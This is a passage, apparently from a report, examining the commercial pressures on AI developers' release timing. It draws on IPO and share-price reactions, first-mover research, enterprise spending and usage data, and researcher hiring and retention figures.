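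Anthropic had planned to price its IPO at between $70 and $78 a share but settled on $83, which valued it at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Trading began on 19 November at $111.50. The price reached $115 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, on a day when American share indexes fell to seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

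The public offering raised $93.5 billion, with $91.6 billion going to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders (Anthropic, 2026). Many press reports give $81.3 billion, which leaves out extra shares that the banks had an option to buy. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. In total, Anthropic raised $117.6 billion before fees, nearly 75% of the shortfall it would face by 2030 if sales stayed at their third-quarter level.

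At the opening ceremony, Dario Amodei promised to pace the training and release of Anthropic's models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He added that the sale had strengthened the company's finances and its resolve. Such a promise is easy to make just after raising money, but it suggests one way that raising money could reduce the pressure to release, at least until the company needs to raise more.

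### How shares move after a launch

Listed companies offer a more direct test because their share prices change within minutes of news. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. Shares in its parent company, Alphabet, hardly moved that day but were roughly 12% higher within a week. Some of the rise must have had other causes, since the investment company Berkshire Hathaway had just disclosed a large stake in Alphabet, and technology shares rallied strongly on 24 November, when Alphabet made its largest gain of the week.

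Other news can move Alphabet's shares just as much. They rose 8% in September 2025 when a judge let Google keep its Chrome browser (Weber and Renbarger, 2025, *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap*). A launch can also lower the share price. Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day in February 2023 after its chatbot Bard made a factual error in a demonstration.

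A company's launch can hurt competitors that have released nothing new themselves. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared share prices after two Chinese launches, DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Both models came close to the best American ones, but R1 undercut them on price by a wider margin. It charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, against $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. (Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.) Kimi K3 cost $15, about half the price of its closest OpenAI competitor.

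| Share or index | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Zhipu AI | Not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |

After R1, investors seem to have feared that developers would need fewer chips. DeepSeek released the model on 20 January, but share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, once people had studied its costs and seen how many were using it. Kimi K3 was released without a similar claim about cheap training, and the share prices of two other Chinese developers fell the most. One of them, Zhipu AI, had until then made the highest-scoring model that anyone could download.

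A developer with one main product can lose a third of its value in two days when a better one appears, which is the clearest sign in the share-price data that developers have reason to fear a rival's launch. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop AI but earn most of their money elsewhere, fell by about 1%. Contracts that let traders bet on the future share prices of OpenAI and Anthropic, both still private, fell by 5.0% and 1.8%, though few people trade them and their prices may mean little.

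Taboga warns against attributing any of these figures to a launch. Companies were publishing quarterly results in both periods. In July 2026, chip shares were also already falling, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again.

Averaging over many launches reduces the influence of such accidents. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines 29 releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. It compares companies whose shares usually rise and fall with AI news to companies whose shares don't. The first group's shares did better by about 1.1 percentage points on average from the day before a release to the day after, adjusted for overall market movement. For 36 releases by less prominent developers, the difference was 0.3 points.

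These averages suggest that frontier launches, unlike the release of R1, raise AI share prices across the sector. They don't measure how much the developer gained. About a third of the 1.1-point difference disappears when the calculation starts on the day of release, so some investors may have anticipated the launches.

Evidence of how investors react to a delay is harder to find, but there is one recent case. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares opened about 7% higher. If investors cared mainly about the next launch, the price should have fallen.

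However, the rise may not have been a reward for caution. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of breaking encryption, and investors may have taken the need for extra security as a sign that the company had an unusually powerful model. The delay also affected a model that Anthropic had not yet trained, rather than a finished one that customers were waiting for.

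### Developers that raised money with nothing to sell

Some investors have backed developers that had no product and no plan to release one soon. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two partners in June 2024. Three months later, when it had about ten employees, it raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion. In April 2025 it raised another $2 billion at $32 billion, still without a product. The company had told investors that it would spend years on research before selling anything, and that its first product would be safe superintelligence.

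Sutskever could offer investors his record. In 2012 he helped create AlexNet, the image-recognition program that convinced many researchers that neural networks worked, and he later led research at OpenAI while it built its GPT models. Investors were also buying a chance, however small, of owning part of the first company to reach superintelligence.

Thinking Machines Lab raised even more at the start. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, announced the company in February 2025, and by July it had raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. By then it had announced a team, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who had helped build ChatGPT, and a general plan to make AI systems easier to customise. It released its first product, Tinker, a tool for adapting existing models, in October.

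Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, also raised hundreds of millions of dollars soon after starting the company in 2021, two years before they launched Claude. A new developer with famous researchers therefore doesn't need to release a model to raise its first billion, and may even find it easier to raise money before customers can compare its product with others.

But founders' reputations have not yet attracted enough money to pay for computing on the scale of the largest developers. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines raised about $5 billion between them in these rounds, which would cover less than four weeks of Anthropic's compute commitments for the year to September 2027. A company can also lose the benefit of a founder's reputation when the founder leaves. One of Safe Superintelligence's founders left for Meta in 2025, and several of Thinking Machines' founders returned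 to OpenAI in January 2026.

### What investors pay for

Revenue best explains a large developer's valuation. In May 2026, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, about 21 times its annualized second-quarter revenue. In November they valued it at about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Realtid's *Investerare prutar på Anthropic* calculated that the $2 trillion valuation some had expected would have been about 30 times. Anthropic launched several models between the two dates, yet the multiple hardly changed.

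In September 2025, Anthropic raised $13 billion after setting out to raise $5 billion, even though its latest flagship model, Opus 4.1, was only a modest improvement on the one before it. Weber and Renbarger attribute investors' enthusiasm to the company's sales, which it expected to grow ninefold over the year.

Investors probably value demonstrated capability too, but its effect is hard to separate from that of sales. Anthropic raised its $65 billion in May 2026, seven weeks after it showed Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners without a general release. Investors might have been responding to what Mythos could do, or to revenue that more than doubled in the same quarter.

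If investors mostly reward revenue, a launch helps a company raise money only after customers have had time to spend on the new model. OpenAI pitched investors about six weeks after Astra came out. Anthropic's timing was worse, because Opus 5.5 added only nine days of sales to the quarter that disappointed investors.

Annualised sales then rose by about $10 billion in October, which is roughly $0.8 billion in extra sales a month. If Opus 5.5 caused all of that rise and Anthropic had launched it a month earlier, third-quarter growth would have been about 54% instead of 47%. That would still have been a sharp slowdown, so an earlier launch would probably not have saved the $2 trillion valuation. But Anthropic now has to publish its results every quarter, which gives it a reason to launch new models early in the quarter. A delay of a few weeks will look more expensive to its managers when it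 pushes a launch into the next quarter.

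## What usage and spending data show about early entry

The cost of delaying a release depends on how long customers stay with the first product they adopt. A developer that tests a model for an extra month loses a month of sales if its customers wait, but it may lose years of sales if they sign up with a rival and stay there.

### The record of pioneers in other industries

In *First-Mover Advantages*, Lieberman and Montgomery (1988) reviewed the research on pioneers and named three main ways they can benefit. A pioneer may stay ahead technically because it has more experience or holds patents. It may secure scarce resources before its rivals do. And its customers may stay because switching to a later brand takes money or effort. But a latecomer can copy what the pioneer paid to develop and wait to see what customers want. It may also arrive with a newer technology or face a pioneer that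 is slow to adapt.

Many studies seemed to show that pioneers usually win. VanderWerf and Mahon reviewed 66 published tests in 1997, and 54 of them favoured pioneers. But they also found that tests measuring market share were far more likely to favour pioneers than tests measuring something like profit, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. Another problem was that the companies in one widely used database classified themselves, and 52% claimed to be pioneers.

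In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) instead identified the pioneers from articles and books, many written when each market was new. The table gives their results for 36 markets, including video recorders, disposable nappies and tyres. It compares the first company to sell a product with the "early leader", the company with the largest share when the market began to grow.

| | First to sell | Early leader |
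|---|---|---|
| Later failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still the market leader | 11% | 53% |

Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years after it in markets that began after the Second World War. Part of the contrast in the table arises because a company counts as an early leader only if it has already succeeded. But the pioneers' results are poor even without that comparison. Their average market share was 10%, compared with about 30% in earlier studies, and about half of that gap exists because those studies left out pioneers that failed. In the post-war markets, the typical pioneer led for only five years. It may still have made good money in that time, but Golder and Tellis did not measure profits.

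Pioneers do worst where products improve quickly. In Golder and Tellis's sample, 67% of pioneers in durable goods failed, compared with 28% in other goods. They attribute the difference to faster technological change. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* also found that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often in markets where later generations of a product were much better. In European mobile telephony, the companies that pioneered second-generation networks lost their advantage in market share and profit when the third generation arrived.

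AI models improve much faster than phone networks did. On this evidence, a developer shouldn't expect to keep customers for long just because it reached them first.

### Why ChatGPT stayed ahead among consumers

ChatGPT is the best counterexample, although it wasn't the first public chatbot. Meta put BlenderBot 3 online in August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT. In Golder and Tellis's terms, ChatGPT was the early leader, the first chatbot that very large numbers of people wanted to use.

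OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023, 800 million in October 2025 and 900 million in February 2026. Google reported 450 million monthly users of its Gemini app in July 2025 and 750 million early in 2026. Meta said in May 2025 that its assistant, Meta AI, had reached a billion monthly users. Monthly counts include people who don't use an app every week, so the Gemini and Meta AI figures overstate their size relative to ChatGPT. Claude had far fewer consumer users over this period.

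ChatGPT's brand explains its lead better than habit does, since people trying a chatbot for the first time probably start with the one they have heard of. By November 2023, the end of ChatGPT's first year, people could also choose Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing Chat or Claude. Two years later ChatGPT had eight times as many weekly users, so at least seven-eighths of them had not been using it every week in November 2023. They can't have picked it because of a habit they formed before it had rivals.

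Stored memory can't explain the early growth either, because OpenAI only began testing memory across conversations in February 2024. It may do more to keep users now, because a chatbot that has stored details about someone's work and family takes time to replace. A rival can shorten that time by helping people transfer their history, as Anthropic has done with an import tool for Claude.

Default placement helps latecomers. Meta put its assistant in WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, and Google put Gemini on Android phones, so people could use them without looking for a chatbot. Both companies gained huge audiences this way despite starting after OpenAI. But someone who occasionally uses the assistant in WhatsApp may still take all their serious questions to ChatGPT.

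Better features also attract consumers quickly. Gemini's monthly users rose from 450 million to 650 million between July and October 2025, a period in which Google released a very popular image editor. This growth did not visibly shrink ChatGPT's audience, which rose from about 700 million weekly users in August to 800 million in October, but OpenAI was worried enough to declare a "code red" that December.

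ChatGPT lacks the network effects that have protected other early leaders on the internet. Social networks and online games become more valuable as more people join, which makes them hard for even a fast follower to dislodge, according to UCLA Anderson Review. A chatbot's usefulness depends little on whether the user's friends use the same one.

### How OpenAI lost its lead among businesses

OpenAI began selling access to its models in June 2020, nearly three years before Anthropic released Claude. OpenAI's technology also powered GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that programmers began using in 2021. If early entry locked in business customers, OpenAI should have kept its lead.

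OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, according to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026). Anthropic's share rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. These estimates come partly from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic and so benefits if the company looks successful.

Ramp, which manages expenses for businesses, independently measures the share of its customers that pay each developer by company card or invoice. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) showed OpenAI still far ahead in October 2025. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that Anthropic passed OpenAI on this measure in April 2026.

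| Month | Businesses paying OpenAI | Businesses paying Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 35.8% | 14.3% |
| December 2025 | 36.8% | 16.7% |
| January 2026 | 35.9% | 19.5% |
| March 2026 | 35.2% | 30.6% |
| April 2026 | 32.3% | 34.4% |

(The March figures are calculated from the changes reported for April.)

Ramp's figures also show Anthropic overtaking OpenAI, but later than Menlo's spending estimates do. Ramp's index measures how many companies pay, not how much they spend or use, as The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) points out. In 2025, Anthropic may have had fewer customers than OpenAI, with each spending more, especially on coding. Menlo's estimates may also have overstated Anthropic's share. Ramp's data is limited too, because its customers are mostly American and it may miss companies that buy models through a cloud provider.

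By October 2026, Anthropic's revenue run rate was also higher than OpenAI's, at $81 billion against $50 billion. The companies calculate run rate differently, and both figures include consumer subscriptions.

### Old customers, new spending

OpenAI lost its lead even though few businesses switch suppliers. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports that only 11% of business teams changed their model supplier in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a supplier they already had. It concludes that companies rarely replace one supplier with another and instead add new ones.

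Most of the change in market share probably came from new spending. Menlo Ventures estimated that business spending on model APIs grew from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by midyear. In a market growing that fast, a supplier can lose nearly half its share and still sell more than before.

In *Anthropic's breakout month* (Kharazian, 2026), Ramp's lead economist reported that 16% of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8% a year earlier. Based on January's figures, that is about four-fifths of Anthropic's customers on Ramp. Kharazian suggested that engineers might prefer one model and sales staff another, in which case companies would keep paying for both. Or companies might be trying out Anthropic before settling on one supplier, in which case the overlap would shrink.

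The share of businesses paying both Anthropic and OpenAI had not shrunk by April. About half of the businesses on Ramp were then paying for any AI, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026). Since 34.4% paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI, at least about 16% must still have been paying both.

Experts disagree about how hard it would be for these companies to switch suppliers. PitchBook argued that Claude Code had become too embedded in software work for customers to give it up easily. But Kharazian (2026), in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, called the cost of switching between models "minimal" and said that OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, did the same tasks more cheaply. Both could be right about different customers, since an individual programmer can change tools in minutes, while a large company may need months to approve a new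 supplier and rebuild its software around it.

If customers find it easier to add a supplier than to drop one, an early launch protects a developer's existing sales better than it secures future ones. OpenAI kept most of its business customers but won a smaller share of later spending by those customers and others.

### Where a new model's users come from

OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets apps reach hundreds of models through one interface, publishes usage data for each model. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) followed 249 of these models from January to April 2025 and looked closely at three launches.

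Use of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet jumped after its launch in February and settled within a few weeks. Use of the previous version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell at the same time, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and the DeepSeek and Llama models did not obviously change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro also gained users quickly, with no clear drop in use of competing models.

The results suggest that new models mostly replace their own predecessors or attract new use. But OpenRouter's daily traffic grew about fivefold during those three months, so a rival could have lost many potential new customers while its usage held steady. Google was also offering a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro free, with usage limits, so its usage is a poor guide to what people would pay for.

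Programmers on OpenRouter used Claude more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini scored higher on a coding benchmark and cost less. Gemini scored 72.9%, against 60.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its reasoning mode, and cost $1.25 per million input tokens, against $3 for Claude. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have strengths that benchmarks don't measure, that its brand may matter, or that coding tools may work better with it.

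A longer study, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), followed OpenRouter until December 2025 and found much less stability. Anthropic's share of use peaked at 50% early in the year. Google's rose to just above 40% by mid-year, and xAI took share from both in late August with its coding model Grok Code Fast 1. The ten most popular models in December accounted for about 60% of all use, and none of them had existed in February.

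These swings are probably larger than those in the wider market, because OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy and its customers are disproportionately start-ups and app developers. Demirer and colleagues also studied more established companies, using records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which mostly sold OpenAI's models at the time. The share of firms using several models in a month grew from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025. But at most of those firms, a single model still accounted for more than 90% of use, which suggests they were trying out the others.

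Apps on OpenRouter seem less tied to a single developer's models. The coding apps Cline and Roo Code both sent substantial traffic to Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models in early 2025. Fradkin could see an app's total use but not each person's, so this may only mean that different programmers using the same app chose different models.

### The users who stay

OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, which has invested in it, studied how long people keep using a model, grouping users by the month they first used it. About 40% of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in the fifth month. People who started later were much more likely to stop using the model.

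a16z's *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect* explains this as a matter of fit. Some people have a task that no earlier model could do, and they stay with the first one that can. Those who arrive later are more often experimenting, or already have a tool that meets their needs, so they move on to the next new model.

If a16z is right, the first model that can do a particular job benefits most, and a developer that launches a month late may lose its most loyal customers to a rival with the same ability. But heavy users tend to try new models immediately, and they might have stayed just as long if the model had come out a month later. A fair test would compare two similar models released at different times, but the study compares early and late users of the same model.

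The 40% also understates loyalty to the developer, because a customer who moves from Claude 4 Sonnet to its successor has left the model but still pays Anthropic.

### How quickly a lead disappears

Early leads in AI lasted much longer than recent ones. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each remained the most capable model for about a year, by the measure Demirer and colleagues use. The lead has changed more often since spring 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 changes of lead in all, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

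Suppose a developer has just finished a model that, if released now, would lead for seven weeks until a rival's next launch. Testing it for another four weeks would cut that lead to three weeks if the rival launches on schedule. The same delay would have taken up less than a tenth of GPT-4's time as the leading model.

A model can keep selling after it loses first place, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. Many customers don't want the best model. In December 2025, the best model scored above 0.7 on the index that Demirer and colleagues use, but about 90% of OpenRouter's traffic went to models scoring 0.6 or less. Programmers paid for high capability and switched to each new version of Claude as soon as it came out. People using AI for trivia and marketing hadn't yet switched to the newest version of their preferred model.

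Falling prices are another cost of waiting. The table converts three estimates of the decline into monthly rates.

| Estimate | Total fall | Fall per month |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest model as good as GPT-4 (Demirer and colleagues) | Factor of 1,000 in two years | 25% |
| Capability of GPT-4's class (Toulouse School of Economics) | About 90% in 16 months | 13% |
| Processing text with AI (Morningstar) | 97% from the end of 2024 to autumn 2026 | About 15% |

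*How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, provides the second estimate and interprets such falling prices as a sign that developers are putting growth ahead of immediate profit.

The price of an existing capability falls by 13% to 25% a month, mostly because other suppliers learn to match it. A developer that holds back a new model for a month doesn't lose that share of the model's value, because it can keep its price up until others match the model. Closed models, which only the developer and its partners can run, usually keep their launch price for as long as they are on sale. Weighted by use, their prices changed in 0.9% of weeks, against 10.5% for open models, which anyone can download and run. The average price per token that OpenRouter's customers paid also stayed roughly constant during 2025, because they kept moving to better models.

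Epoch AI estimates that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, which sets a rough limit on how long that price can last. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost almost 90% less than closed models with similar scores. Even so, many customers choose closed models. Open models' share of use on OpenRouter rose from about 25% to 45% between January and August 2025, then fell back to 25% by December as customers took up xAI's new closed models. In a later report, *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, Ramp found no visible loss of business customers at OpenAI or Anthropic because of cheap Chinese models.

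### When to be first, and when to be best

Economists Farrell and Klemperer explain that companies compete hardest for customers who will later find it difficult to leave, often by offering low introductory prices. By the same logic, a developer has the strongest reason to be first when launching a new kind of product, because people have not yet formed a habit or learned a brand name. ChatGPT's history suggests that attracting people at that stage can bring in hundreds of millions of users. But BlenderBot 3 came earlier and gained little from it, so a product also has to be good enough for people to keep using it. A developer that rushes out a weak version may only show a better-prepared rival what customers want.

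With an upgrade to an existing product, most customers wait for their supplier's next version, so a developer that releases one a month late keeps most of its current sales but may miss new spending. Menlo estimates that business spending on model access grew by about 16% a month in the first half of 2025. At that rate, if a developer with 40% of the market kept its current sales but won no new business for a month, its share would fall to about 35%. It could win some of that back with its next model, because customers readily add suppliers.

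The pressure to have the best model in any given month therefore comes more from the pursuit of growth than from the risk of losing customers permanently, and it returns with every new model. It is strongest in coding, where customers adopt new models fastest and pay for high capability. A developer that sells mainly to consumers can usually release an upgrade a few weeks late without serious harm, especially if its app is already on their phones.

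## What hiring and retention data show about public prestige

Developers compete for researchers as well as customers. If the best candidates want to publish their findings or work on products the public has heard of, a company that keeps its work private may struggle to hire them. Economists have spent decades studying scientists' wish to publish, though mostly among biologists.

### What scientists give up in order to publish

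Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, asked whether scientists accept lower pay for a job that lets them publish. Comparing pay across employers can give the wrong answer, because the best scientists may get both higher salaries and more freedom. For example, one scientist might be able to earn $125,000 in a job that forbids publishing or $100,000 in one that allows it, while a less able scientist could earn $80,000 in the first job or $70,000 in the second. If the abler scientist chooses to publish and the other doesn't, the job that allows publishing seems to pay $20,000 more, even though either scientist would earn less by publishing.

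Stern avoided this problem by comparing different offers made to the same person. He surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral job, and his main sample was 164 offers to 66 people, according to Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*. Offers with more scientific freedom did not pay less across the whole sample, but they did when he compared offers to the same person. In that comparison, offers that included permission to publish paid roughly 25% less. The result held when Stern left out university jobs.

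The sample was small, and jobs that allow publishing may have other attractions that the survey didn't measure. Scientists may also accept lower salaries in these jobs mainly because publishing helps them get a better job later.

In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would need to work at companies with different publishing rules. Many had only a weak wish to publish, and some saw it as a burden, but more capable scientists wanted more money to give up publishing. A company that restricts publishing could therefore fill most of its posts at normal salaries and still find it expensive to hire the best people.

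### Papers as a way to recruit AI researchers

Companies usually want to keep their findings from competitors while their scientists want to publish, and *Bread Upon the Waters* describes the outcome as a bargain between them. In *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Ahmed used 200 million job advertisements and 1.1 million publications to study this bargain in the American AI industry. Recruiting led companies to publish more, mainly in the fields where they were hiring. They seem to publish partly to recruit, but a company can publish a paper without releasing a model.

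Papers also help companies find researchers. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) studied about 18,000 first-time submitters to a leading AI conference. It compared authors whose papers were accepted with similar authors whose papers received similar reviews but were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six large technology companies by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, who have had the least time to build a reputation.

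Five years after moving, these researchers' publication output had fallen by about 57% relative to that of researchers who took tenure-track university jobs. The six companies include Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Still, the results suggest that many AI researchers will accept publishing less if the job is attractive enough in other ways.

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) found that the top 1% of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. Some of the extra pay may compensate them for secrecy, but companies would probably have had to raise pay anyway as demand for AI skills grew.

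### Google DeepMind's tighter publication rules

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Papers had to pass a stricter internal review, and some strategically sensitive work on generative AI had to wait six months. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

DeepMind's hiring has since looked weaker. In the second quarter of 2023, it hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two, according to Zeki Data figures in Nolan (2026), *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Zeki's researchers think the new rules may have contributed.

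The only evidence for that is the timing, and several other things changed too. Current and former staff told Nolan about large cash offers from rivals, frustration with Google's position in AI, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Of the people who left DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If freedom to publish had been their main concern, more would probably have gone to universities rather than to other companies with commercial secrets.

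Some researchers also disliked the push to release products. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 had expected a research laboratory, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Frequent launches make an AI developer less attractive to people like that.

### Which developers keep their staff

The best-known figures on retention come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers using a database of more than 650 million people. SignalFire defines its retention rate as the share of new hires still at the company at the end of their second year, according to Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025). The table compares SignalFire's 2025 figures with Zeki's.

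| Developer | New hires who stayed two years (SignalFire) | People hired for each one who left (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

The newest edition, SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026), reports that 9.2% of staff at six AI developers work in human resources and recruiting, a higher share than at large technology companies. It doesn't update the retention rates.

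Fame alone does not explain these differences, since OpenAI had the most famous AI product in the world but kept a smaller share of its new hires than Anthropic did. Everyone in SignalFire's Anthropic figure must have joined by about May 2023, two months after the company launched Claude. Many of them therefore chose Anthropic before it had a public product, though they may have stayed because Claude later did well.

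Fortune (2025) reported that SignalFire also found engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. The ratio for moves between DeepMind and Anthropic was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. If these ratios compare numbers of people, they partly reflect the companies' sizes. If engineers at two companies were equally likely to move to the other, a company with four times as many engineers would lose four for each one it gained.

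Growth distorts Zeki's ratios in a similar way. Suppose two companies each lose 10% of their staff in a year. One that doubles in size must hire 11 people for each one who leaves, while one that grows by 25% must hire only 3.5. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022 and DeepMind's by 27%, so Anthropic would have a much higher ratio even if people were equally happy at both.

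### Meta's offers after Llama 4

Meta's hiring campaign in 2025 suggests that money can make up for a weak reputation. The Llama 4 models it released that April disappointed many programmers, and Meta had advertised a leaderboard score from a version it had not released. Over the summer, according to OODA Loop, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally offered researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple jobs in a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

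Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive replied that only a few senior people had received offers that large, and that these were not simply signing bonuses. Meta's package for one young researcher, Matt Deitke, was worth about $250 million over four years, according to press reports.

Meta's offers worked, at least in part. The company hired several researchers from OpenAI, including Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT and became the new unit's chief scientist. It also attracted more of DeepMind's departing staff than OpenAI did in the year to August 2026. But at least two recruits returned to OpenAI within about a month.

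A large developer can offset a weak reputation with higher pay. Paying 50 key researchers an extra $10 million each per year would cost $500 million, about what Anthropic earned in three days in the third quarter of 2026. A month without a new model could cost the developer far more in lost sales. For a company of that size, recruiting is therefore probably a weaker reason to release quickly than revenue, though a small developer could not match such offers.

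The public release of Llama 4 seems to have made Meta's hiring harder. A developer that wants to impress job candidates has a reason to hold back a model it thinks will disappoint them.

### Credit, computing power, shares and mission

A researcher might join an AI developer to get public credit for a famous model, to work with the developer's best internal models and compute, to own its shares, or because they believe in its mission. Of these reasons, only public credit requires the developer to release a model.

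Public credit probably matters most to people early in their careers, as the conference study suggests. Well-known researchers can raise money on their reputations without another launch, as the founders of Safe Superintelligence did. David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, left and raised $1.1 billion for his new company, Ineffable Intelligence.

Credit can also help rivals identify whom to hire. Nolan reports that 13 of the 29 named authors of the paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, have since left the company. The paper came out five years ago. The AlphaFold2 authors don't seem to have left unusually fast, since DeepMind would lose about 13 of any 29 people over those five years if it kept 78% of its staff over every two years.

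A developer can give researchers its strongest models and plenty of chips without releasing anything. Delaying a launch may leave researchers more chips. Job candidates can't easily judge an unreleased model, but they can ask friends who work at the company, and the developer could let a few candidates try the model in confidence.

Hiring researchers who care about a company's mission can give it a reason to release more slowly. Jacob Coxon, who had helped train GPT-4o at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. If many of Anthropic's researchers joined for the same reason, the company could lose staff if it rushed out a dangerous model.

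When employees stay at an AI company, it is hard to tell whether they believe in its mission or want to profit from its shares. Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers in 2025 because he thought it unfair to equally talented staff whom Meta hadn't approached, and he said that employees were staying anyway. Staying also paid well, because Anthropic's valuation tripled between March and September that year.

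### How share sales tie pay to valuation

Staff at a private developer can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares of people who had worked there for at least two years, with a limit of $2 million each. It based the price on the $61.5 billion valuation from its March funding round, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. A launch that persuaded investors to pay more in that round would also have raised the price staff received.

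Anthropic bought or helped employees sell billions of dollars of shares while it was private, and OpenAI's programmes were larger, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026). By its listing in November 2026, Anthropic's valuation was about 24 times its level at the 2025 buyback. The share price rose less because the company had issued new shares, but even a tenfold rise would have turned $200,000 of shares into $2 million.

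Owning shares gives staff a reason to welcome launches that investors like. But most employees don't choose release dates, and one person's work rarely changes a company's valuation. Shares are probably a stronger motive for the executives who choose the dates.

Going public changes when employees can sell their shares. Anthropic let employees sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and will let them sell another 35% after its first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most employees must set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US rules require them to wait at least 30 days between setting these terms and selling, and Anthropic will make many employees wait 60.

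An employee who learns that a strong model is coming next week can't quickly sell shares to profit from it. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that Anthropic's co-founders can't sell most of their shares for a year. They therefore gain little from a launch that lifts the price for only a few weeks.

Anthropic's first results as a listed company are an exception. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that up to 1.7 billion shares could become available for sale just after the company publishes its annual results for 2026. These shares would be worth about $141 billion at the offer price of $83, though some belong to outside investors. Many people at the company would benefit from good news shortly before that date. Even so, Anthropic announced the delay in training its next model only 11 days after listing, when most staff could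 sell no more than a tenth of their shares.

### Staff who want more caution

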